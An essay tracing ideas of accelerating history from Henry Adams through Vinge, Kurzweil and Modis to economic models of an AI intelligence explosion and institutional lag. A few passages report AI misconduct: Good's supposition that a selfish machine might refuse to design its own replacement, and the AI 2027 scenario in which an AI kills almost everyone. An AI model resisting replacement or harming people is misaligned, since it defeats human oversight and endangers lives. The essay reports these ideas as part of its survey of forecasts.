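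Adams was most interested in what the law meant for the mind. By 1900, he wrote, an average mind could no longer even understand the problems of science. He predicted that Americans alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that another generation of growth at the same rate "would require a new social mind". The mind had always managed to react to new forces, but this time "it would need to jump". He thought that resistance was useless and that a teacher could only help students learn to react. He also mentioned less dramatic endings, in which the mind would quickly regain its equilibrium if it behaved like an explosive, or reach its limits of growth if it behaved like a vegetable.

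Adams's coal law failed soon after he published it. After about 1910, coal output took around half a century to double. The world produced a little under 0.8 billion tonnes of coal in 1900 and about nine billion a year in the mid-2020s, roughly a twelvefold rise. Under the law, the useful power from coal should have doubled twelve times by 2020, growing about four-thousandfold. More efficient engines closed only part of the gap. Power stations turned roughly 5% of the energy in coal into electricity in 1900 and now average more than a third. Even engines that wasted nothing would bring the total increase to only about 240-fold, or fewer than eight doublings. Steamships also fell behind Adams's rate, which implies a liner of nearly 800,000 horsepower by 1952. The *United States*, the fastest liner ever built, entered service that year with about 240,000.

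Even counting the oil and gas that took over from coal, total fossil fuel use has grown only a little over twentyfold since 1900, which is between four and five doublings. A defender of Adams could switch to a measure that has grown faster, such as computing power. Adams himself suggested an alternative, the number of people doing scientific research, which he called the "truest measure". Switching measures makes the law very hard to disprove, because something in an industrial society is always doubling.

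### Phases and square roots

Adams finished a more ambitious essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", in January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Adams's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title refers to the work of the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs on phases of matter. Ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, which passes suddenly from one to the next at a critical point that depends on temperature and pressure. Adams treated human thought as a substance of this kind. He replaced pressure with the attraction that nature's forces exert on people who want to use them, and temperature with acceleration.

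In Adams's theory, a phase ends when thought changes direction. He found the clearest case between 1500 and 1700, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes turned thought from religion to mechanics. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 and counted everything before it as one religious phase. He argued that the move from many gods to one had concentrated religious thought without changing its direction. The discovery of radium and the spread of the dynamo suggested to him that an electric phase was beginning around 1900. He expected an "ethereal" phase to follow, named after the ether, a substance that physicists of the time believed filled all space.

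He then needed a rule for how long each phase lasted. In 1904 he had compared the human mind to a comet falling towards the sun, but he now decided that comets accelerate too slowly. By his estimate, the forces at society's disposal had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold increase. He instead used what he called the electric law of squares, under which the average movement in each phase is the square of that in the phase before, as in the series 6, 36, 1,296. Each phase therefore lasts the square root of the previous phase's duration.

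| Calculation | Religious phase (years) | Mechanical phase (years) | Electric phase (years) | Ethereal phase (years) | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, mechanical phase 1600–1900 | 90,000 | 300 | about 17.5 | about 4 | 1921 |
| Adams's alternative, 1600–2000 | 160,000 | 400 | 20 | 4.5 | about 2025 |
| 1600–1900, counted in months | 1,080,000 | 300 | 5 | 0.65 | 1905 |
| 1600–1900, counted in centuries | 900 | 300 | 173 | 132 | 2205 |

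Adams gave the dates 1921 and 2025 himself. The calculations in months and centuries apply his square-root rule to the same three hundred years and show that it isn't a law, because the result depends on the unit and nothing in his theory justifies choosing years. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years, whereas Adams got seventeen and a half years.

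The arithmetic also does not bring the series to an end. The square root of any number above one is still above one, so a phase of about four years would be followed by phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and then by endless phases of slightly more than a year. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the intervals add up to a finite total. Adams's series stops in 1921 because he had run out of phases and could imagine only pure mathematics beyond the ether.

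Adams wrote that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in that year, but he did not predict infinite progress. One outcome he thought possible was "an indefinitely long stationary period, such as John Stuart Mill foresaw". The other was that people would gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour. Mill, the English philosopher and economist, expected growth in wealth and population to stop and thought that people might live better for it. In 1904 Adams had mocked the old men who died believing this.

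Later summaries leave out the stationary period. Fisher and Severini, for example, write that Adams expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams used that phrase to describe how the twentieth century as a whole would look on his curve. He gave 2025 as an alternative date for the end of the last phase.

It's hard to know how seriously Henry Adams meant this. Brooks recalled that Henry loved to startle his guests with paradoxes but was "intensely serious" about his philosophy. Henry described the exercise as guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing". Hatch considers the essay a failure because its scientific language hides its metaphors, and thinks Adams did better when he used the dynamo openly as an image.

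Hatch also compares Adams with the inventor Nikola Tesla, who in 1900 likewise treated humanity as a mass that a force sets in motion. Tesla concluded that human energy could keep growing with no practical limit, while Adams thought the world was using up its available energy and would soon reach a limit. Since both applied the same physics to society, their opposite forecasts must have come mainly from their other assumptions.

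### From a law of history to a singularity

Writers on AI usually trace the idea of a singularity in history to John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to design early computers. Their source is one sentence in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir by a friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as we know it could not continue.

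Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation with von Neumann, who had since died. Ulam gave no date for it, did not mention intelligent machines, and did not make clear which of the two had come up with the phrase. By 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was quoting part of Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words. Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), points out that progress in the sentence only "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, which he takes as a strong hint that the singularity is an illusion.

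"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Some functions grow towards infinity as they approach a certain point. Near an essential singularity, a function instead comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small a neighbourhood of the point you examine. Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians and would have known this. If they meant the term strictly, they were talking about a loss of predictability more than about infinite progress, though Ulam may have used "essential" in its everyday sense.

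Ulam also recorded that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but none did. Ulam suspected that his friend's view of historical events was too purely rational.

Vernor Vinge arrived at the term "singularity" separately. In a short article in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, partly reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for the word, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly describing a problem he faced as a science fiction writer. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep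 the world intelligible.

Vinge came across von Neumann's remark only when he was looking for forerunners of his own idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, which on its own would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge considered the essential event to be the creation of a mind greater than the human one.

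His main argument is an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because each change has to succeed or fail in the real world. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that could run such tests much faster than people can would be as far beyond them as they are beyond other animals.

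Vinge listed four ways to create such a mind: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Based on this trend, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's argument therefore depends less on the growth curve than Adams's does on the coal curve. Slower hardware progress than Vinge expected would delay his singularity but leave his argument about minds unaffected, whereas Adams had no other argument if coal output stopped doubling.

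Vinge also described in advance what failure would look like. In 1993 he wrote that if the sceptics were right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. In his 2005 talk, he suggested that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential progress in chips would then produce only linear progress in what computers could do. The signs would be failures of large software projects and customers who no longer wanted faster machines. He imagined a future civilisation running on layers of programs accumulated over thousands of years, with specialists in "software archeology".

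### Kurzweil's chain of curves and Modis's single one

Kurzweil went back to looking for a law that covered all of history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he argued that the evolution of both living things and technology speeds up because each stage uses the methods that the previous stage produced. He added that people invest more in improving computers as they become more cost-effective, and concluded that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Such growth is faster than exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, never becomes infinite at a finite date.

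Kurzweil's best evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his figures, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Over the century, engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Each of these five methods improved exponentially until it was exhausted, and then another replaced it. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 without stopping the growth of computing. On his theory, each technology follows an S-curve, in which rapid growth eventually levels off, but overall growth continues because new technologies replace old ones.

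He also applied the law to progress in general, writing that its overall rate was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure is about right if each decade counts at the rate it reaches in its final year (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460), but smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. A more serious problem is that "progress", unlike computing speed, has no unit, so nobody can check whether the world has had ten or a hundred years' worth of it since 2001.

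Kurzweil agreed that growth rates would remain finite. He said the singularity would seem a rupture only to people with present-day brains, and expected people to keep up by merging with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his long-standing predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can do, and that by 2045 the merger will have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold.

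Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, is a physicist who became a business forecaster. Some of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's research. Modis holds that natural growth is never exponential for long, because its rate depends both on how much has grown and on how much room is left. The equation is dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M), where X is the size reached, M is the ceiling and α sets the speed. While X is small, the last factor is close to one and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows.

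Modis calculated that an exponential matched to an S-curve is only 15% higher than the S-curve when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling. He thought most people would recognise the difference at about that point, when the final level is still some seven times the present one. For American oil production, transistors per chip and world population, he judged that growth began to have a serious effect on society at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. At most, a fourteenfold increase could follow, which he considered too little to cause alarm. In answer to Kurzweil's chain, he argued that small S-curves fit together into larger ones, which also level off.

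Modis's equation shows that growth will slow but not when, and his own forecasts show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling. From data for the early 2000s, he calculated that internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure at around 92% and still rising, though they add that Modis meant his forecast as a rough indication. Modis also expected use outside America and the European Union to rise from 18% to 33% in ten years, and to grow further only once poorer countries had the infrastructure. By the mid-2020s, at least two-thirds of the world's people were online.

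The oil forecast failed in a more instructive way. Modis published his S-curve for American oil production in 2012, just as shale drilling was taking off, and in 2018 annual output passed its previous peak of 1970. A new technique had started a new curve, as Kurzweil's theory predicts. But a new technique doesn't always arrive in time. American coal output peaked in 2008 at about 1.2 billion tons, roughly four times the figure Adams gave, and has since fallen by more than half.

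Kurzweil and Modis have also argued over lists of milestones such as the first life, the use of fire and printing. Modis wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that if the gaps between milestones were still shrinking exponentially, new ones should have arrived in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, and his S-curve put the next one at around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counted AI as a milestone as important as the internet and expected the next in about 2050. By that count, a milestone had arrived years earlier than he had forecast. Modis (2026) still argues that the rapid rise in novelty may soon begin to slow, partly because it has followed the growth rate of world population, which rose and then fell.

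Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, re-examined the same milestones in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* and found that they fit a hyperbola, the type of curve that von Foerster had fitted to population. He interprets the curve's singularity as the start of a long decline in the pace of change rather than an explosion. A list of a few dozen dates is evidently not enough to choose between the three curves or to predict what happens next.

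A deeper defect of the lists is that they favour recent events. Suppose someone picks one turning point from ten billion years ago, one from a billion years ago, and so on by powers of ten down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so history appears to accelerate towards the present. A list made the same way in 1500 would have shown history accelerating towards 1500. People do tend to remember the past like this, listing the telephone, radio and television separately but putting a million years of stone tools under one heading. In 2005 Kurzweil combined fifteen lists by different authors to reduce the effect of personal choice, but combining them doesn't remove a bias that all fifteen authors probably shared.

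### Acceleration as people experience it

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American journalist Alvin Toffler used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation people suffer when they go through too much change in too short a time. He divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent the first 650 in caves, could write only during the last seventy or so, and during the 800th developed most of the goods they now use every day. As a measurement, this has the same bias towards recent events as the milestone lists, but Toffler used it mainly to show how much of the modern world a single generation had to get used to.

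Toffler's central idea was transience. People were keeping their possessions, homes, jobs, friends and beliefs for shorter periods, so they had to make new choices and form new ties more often. For evidence of harm he relied on research by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to events such as a marriage, a bereavement or a change of job. Sailors in the American navy with more points tended to fall ill more often. Later research confirmed the link but found it weak. Toffler thought change could still be controlled. He wanted governments to assess new technologies before they spread, and he suggested setting up communities where people could live at a slower pace.

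Claims like his have appeared in every generation. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, an article from a Washington think tank, quotes Toffler's view that the changes of his time were "the second great divide in human history", alongside a very similar passage from 2014. The article argues that technology has not sped up. American factories made 4,192 motor vehicles in 1900 and 3.6 million in 1923, a transformation at least as fast as any since. If people felt overwhelmed in 1900, in 1970 and in 2014, the feeling is poor evidence that change was faster at the later dates, though it could still accurately describe how each generation lived.

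The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa explained how people could feel a constant acceleration even if invention did not speed up. In *Social Acceleration* (2005; English edition 2013) he distinguished three things that can speed up:

- **Technology:** people deliberately make transport, communication and production faster.
- **Social change:** jobs, family arrangements and knowledge go out of date sooner, so past experience is a reliable guide for a shorter time.
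- **The pace of life:** people fit more activities and experiences into each day, often by rushing, multitasking or cutting out breaks.

Time-saving technology should slow the pace of life, but life speeds up whenever the number of tasks grows faster than the time per task falls. Suppose a clerk could write ten letters in two hours and can now write ten e-mails in one. The clerk saves an hour if the number of messages stays the same. But if e-mail is so cheap and quick that everyone sends four times as many messages, the clerk spends four hours a day on them.

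Rosa argued that the three kinds of acceleration form a circle, each driving the next. New technology changes how people work and live together, as the internet did for shops and newspapers. When their surroundings change faster, people have to keep updating their skills, equipment and contacts just to stay where they are. Rosa compared this to standing on a slope that is sliding away. The effort leaves people short of time, so they want faster technology.

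The sociologist Hartmut Rosa measured the speed of social change against the length of a generation. In early modern Europe, a son commonly took up his father's trade. In the industrial age, people tended to choose an occupation and keep it for life, and by the late twentieth century many expected to change occupations several times. This measure is easier to check than Kurzweil's years of progress because historians and statisticians have records of occupations, marriages and house moves.

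The pace of life is the least certain of the three. Time diaries, in which people record their daily activities, show that Americans had several more hours of leisure a week in 2003 than in 1965. Rosa could reply that he was counting activities per hour, not hours of leisure, and that people with more free time can still feel rushed if they try to do more in it. Researchers have much less evidence on how many activities people fit into an hour than on how long they work.

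Rosa also named forces that drive the circle from outside. Competition makes time worth money to a business. People who no longer count on an afterlife may feel that the best way to live fully is to pack more experience into the years they have. Adams thought no one could slow a law of nature, but all of Rosa's causes are things that people do. Rosa nevertheless doubted that individuals could escape alone. If a worker answers e-mail only once a week, colleagues and customers still expect a reply the same day.

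## The view that AI will speed up its own improvement

Adams and Kurzweil each extended a rising curve, whereas the theory of the intelligence explosion starts from a causal feedback loop in which research produces better AI, and better AI can do more of the research. An intelligence explosion begins when machines take over the role that engineers played in Butler's account. Adams could not work out from coal figures when the doubling would stop. With a feedback loop, we can at least list what would stop it, such as a shortage of chips or ideas becoming too hard to find.

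### Good's argument and its premises

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea that AI will speed up its own improvement to a 1959 paper by I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained how people might start the process. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and our ancestors were human for only about a million of them. A machine to match the baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one to match the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected science to advance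 far faster from then on than it ever had.

Good also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He recognised that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", but thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

Good's 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the paper's first sentence, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good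 1964*, Good claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

Good (1965) overstated his case when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as three premises that a critic can attack separately. The equivalence premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as themselves. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards, by which Chalmers meant within decades. The amplification premise is that AI far beyond the human level will follow soon after that. Chalmers added the condition that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way.

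Whether the extension premise is true depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Biological reproduction already produces human-level minds, but parents cannot refine the process to produce ever cleverer children. An exact simulation of a brain would be no cleverer than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning was a better candidate because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

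The amplification premise requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if these gains continued forever, they would compound to only about 21%.

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replied that the argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and something people care about. He found the link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. Choosing a scale to measure improvement is a harder problem. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating system. But as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in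 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so on another natural scale the same programs have improved exponentially.

### Solomonoff puts numbers on the loop

Good gave no equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did. The author was an American pioneer of AI who supposed that machines would one day join the people who make computers cheaper. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and set the human community equal to 1. He wrote x for the computing power a dollar buys and R for yearly spending on artificial researchers. Two equations connect them:

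- dc/dt = Rx, so the community grows faster when money buys more computing power.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac, so computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community.

Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date whenever R is positive. The date depends surprisingly little on the budget. If the first year's spending would buy the equivalent of the entire human community, this takes 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that money, it takes 21.5 years.

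Solomonoff estimated that by about 2025, ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year would then lead to the "infinity point" about eleven years later. He took this to mean that the equations would break down before that date, and he predicted only that the scientific community would become at least a hundred times larger.

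Solomonoff's second equation is the weak point. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however much they have already discovered. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If Solomonoff's equation were right, that increase would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

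In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system) divided by "recalcitrance" (the system's resistance to improvement). Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, improvement speeds up if recalcitrance does not rise too steeply. Bostrom thought that a take-off, if one happened, would probably be explosive, but he had no measurement of recalcitrance.

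### The simplest feedback model

Economists supplied a way to express recalcitrance as a number. In the simplest model, the ability of AI, A, grows at a rate of k times A to the power (λ − β), where k is a constant. The return to research effort, λ, would be 1 if twice the research labour produced twice the progress. It is usually lower because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions gains that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

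The formula comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a fixed number of human researchers make slower and slower progress because of β. If AI does the research instead, the amount of research labour equals the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. Improving efficiency therefore adds research labour, even without more chips. Ord notes that A in such models usually measures efficiency, so strictly the models describe an explosion of labour. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

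Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the extra labour raises the growth rate by 74%, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by 29%. Together they make growth 23% faster, so the next doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. If λ − β is −0.3 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The table gives the length of each doubling in months if the first takes twelve.

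| Doubling | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 12 | 78.0 |
| First ten together | 56 | 120 | 363 |
| All doublings | about 64 | no limit | no limit |

Ten doublings, which multiply ability about a thousandfold, take less than five years in the left-hand column and about thirty in the right-hand one, although the first year is the same in both. AI improves itself in the right-hand column too, and never stops, so self-improvement alone is not enough for an explosion. An explosion also requires λ to be greater than β.

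Many papers report the ratio of λ to β, which passes 1 at the same threshold. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion once AI does all the research, and newer systems are probably approaching the point where one could begin. Ord is more cautious about what such measurements can show. Near the threshold, a small error in λ or β can reverse the forecast, and the returns may change as AI improves.

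### Chips, human tasks and waiting times

The simplest model assumes that research needs only labour. AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so a company with a million researchers might still have to wait for chips. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. Suppose that labour and computing power count equally and the stock of chips is fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour increases research output by 82%, and unlimited labour only doubles it. With an elasticity of 2, ten times the labour increases output more than fourfold, and adding more labour can increase it without limit.

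*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research. Labour replaces computing power easily in the baseline model, but poorly in a second model built around experiments at the frontier. Which result holds depends on whether tests on small models show what will work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers can do a great deal with the chips they have. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips would probably prevent an explosion driven by software alone.

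Work that AI cannot do sets a similar limit. If people still do a tenth of the research and take as long over it as before, even infinitely fast AI can make research overall only ten times faster. If their share falls to a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a general condition, in which long-run research capacity grows at the slower of two rates: the rate at which effective computing power increases, and the rate at which AI loosens the limit by taking over human tasks. If an AI system cannot choose good research questions, for example, making copies of it ever cheaper would eventually stop helping.

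Each cycle of the feedback loop also takes time. An AI agent can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but a better training process takes months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects these times to shrink as AI takes over the work, and then to reach a minimum. In the sequence he considers plausible, AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as the loop gets shorter, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once the loop can get no shorter, and finally levels off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks or the available training data allowed no further gains.

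Outside computing, researchers wait longer for experimental results. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a more intelligent scientist chooses better experiments but cannot make a given experiment run faster. In his simulations, an agent that picks the best available experiment 90% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. That limit follows largely from his assumptions, including that every test has a fixed duration, though a more intelligent scientist might invent a shorter test. Luuk, who works in drug research at Pfizer, accepts that the limits are much weaker in purely digital fields. Since most work on AI software is digital, his argument counts more against a sudden leap in medicine or manufacturing than against AI speeding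 up its own improvement.

### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about who would gain from AI that speeds up its own improvement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky predicted that a single AI would go from modest ability to far beyond the rest of the world in weeks or hours. He called this "FOOM", though he thought even two years would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson also expected growth to become much faster at some point in the following century, but across the whole economy and over several years.

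Yudkowsky argued that AI would differ from every earlier inventor because it could rewrite its own algorithms, and so improve the thing that makes the improvements. Evolution produced the human brain, and people used it to invent writing and science, which changed what people knew but left the brain's circuitry as it was. Since all past records of growth come from minds that stayed the same, Yudkowsky told Hanson that anyone who extended them past the point where AI begins to rewrite itself was "drawing the wrong graph". He compared the threshold for self-sustaining improvement to that of a nuclear reactor, in which a reaction dies out if each neutron leads to the release of 0.9994 more on average and grows without further help if the figure is 1.0006.

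Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team exceptionally productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's method was not recursive enough, because the engineers' brains stayed the same.

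Hanson came to see the main disagreement as being about locality, or whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge it accumulates. If content matters most, and developers share standards and copy one another, the whole industry improves together. To leave the others behind, one project would need a long run of powerful discoveries about architecture. Hanson calculated that twenty discoveries that each doubled a system's power would multiply it a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough to overtake the world.

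Later developments have supported parts of both positions. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it hopeless because he saw intelligence as the ability to learn. Large language models depend on enormous quantities of content, but they learn it from text through a general architecture. Hanson has done better so far on whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest. Several companies have stayed fairly close together, partly because they hire one another's staff and read one another's papers. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens after AI takes over most of the research, so human-led progress is weak evidence against it.

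Hanson acknowledged that the dispute has practical consequences. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he granted that if a local explosion might happen soon, it could make more sense for people outside the field to worry about controlling AI today.

### What take-off analysts expect for society

The first forecasts were fairly cheerful. I. J. Good expected medicine to cause overpopulation and robots to cause unemployment, and hoped that the machines would suggest remedies. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two machines would probably meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He guessed the date as 1978.

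Solomonoff was more worried about the pace. A scientific community a hundred times larger could produce a century of inventions in one year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving within twelve months, and borrowed Toffler's phrase "future shock" for the result. He thought people had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped that machines would explain each invention and forecast the results of policies, but he saw that publishing a forecast can change what people do and so make the forecast wrong.

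Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a milder version of the same idea, in which a century of technological progress happens in a decade. At that rate, a four-year term of government would contain forty years of change, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would take place in 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for some decisions themselves, because advanced AI may arrive too late to help with them.

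Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar figure for biology in an October 2024 essay also called *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He rejected much faster estimates for roughly Luuk's reason, that cell growth and clinical trials can only go so fast, and added that laws and habits also slow progress.

The analysts also expect power to become concentrated. Ord points out that faster progress widens the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. If research runs ten times faster, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old rate. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company whose AI makes a year of progress in algorithms every week by September 2027. In one ending, the AI kills almost everyone. In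 the other, a small committee of executives and officials keeps control of the AI and holds more power than any government has had.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, argues that a leader with loyal AI systems would no longer need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Amodei applied the same reasoning to workers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writing that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for the whole population. In a take-off, workers would have much less time than in Kulveit and colleagues' gradual scenario to bargain for a share of the new wealth while they still had leverage.

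These predictions depend on the same limits as the explosion. If a few human tasks keep holding research back, the people who do them become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, and they could bargain for high pay. A shortage of chips would slow the explosion, but it would also give whoever owned the chips control over how much research anyone else could do.

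## The view that institutions set the pace of technological revolutions

Models of an intelligence explosion describe progress within research. Before the rest of society can change, someone has to turn the results into products, people have to decide to use them, and workplaces and laws have to adapt. Historians and economists of industrial change mostly write about these later steps. Like Ellul and Kurzweil, they think technology transforms society, but they think organisations, law and habit determine how quickly. In their accounts, the change happens in stages over decades.

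### Toynbee's revolution and Ogburn's lag

French writers were already comparing the spread of machinery to a political revolution in the 1820s. Arnold Toynbee, an Oxford economist who lectured on the subject in 1881 and 1882, made "industrial revolution" a common term in English. He died in 1883, and his friends put together *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England* (1884) largely from students' notes.

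Toynbee began his account in 1760 and described the new spinning machines and James Watt's steam engine, but he thought the essence of the revolution was "the substitution of competition for the mediaeval regulations" that had controlled how people produced and shared wealth. In his view, the decay of those regulations let factory owners use the machines as they liked. He wrote that free competition "may produce wealth without producing well-being", and he credited factory laws and trade unions with later restraining it.

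Later research supports him on the gap between wealth and well-being. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that British output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept up with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. In Manchester, hand-loom weavers whose trade the power loom had ruined worked up to eighteen hours a day for collapsing pay.

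The American sociologist William Ogburn called this kind of delay cultural lag. In *Social Change* (1922), he distinguished material culture, such as tools and factories, from the "adaptive culture" of rules and customs for living with it, and argued that the adaptive culture usually changes later.

Ogburn's most detailed example was the law on accidents at work. Under the common law, an injured worker had to prove that the employer was at fault, and usually lost the case if a fellow worker had caused the accident. This was tolerable in a small workshop with hand tools. By about 1870, many Americans worked beside fast machinery that could maim someone without anyone being clearly to blame, and most injured workers received little or nothing. American states began to pass lasting compensation laws, under which employers paid for injuries regardless of fault, only around 1910. Ogburn counted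 the decades of delay as lag.

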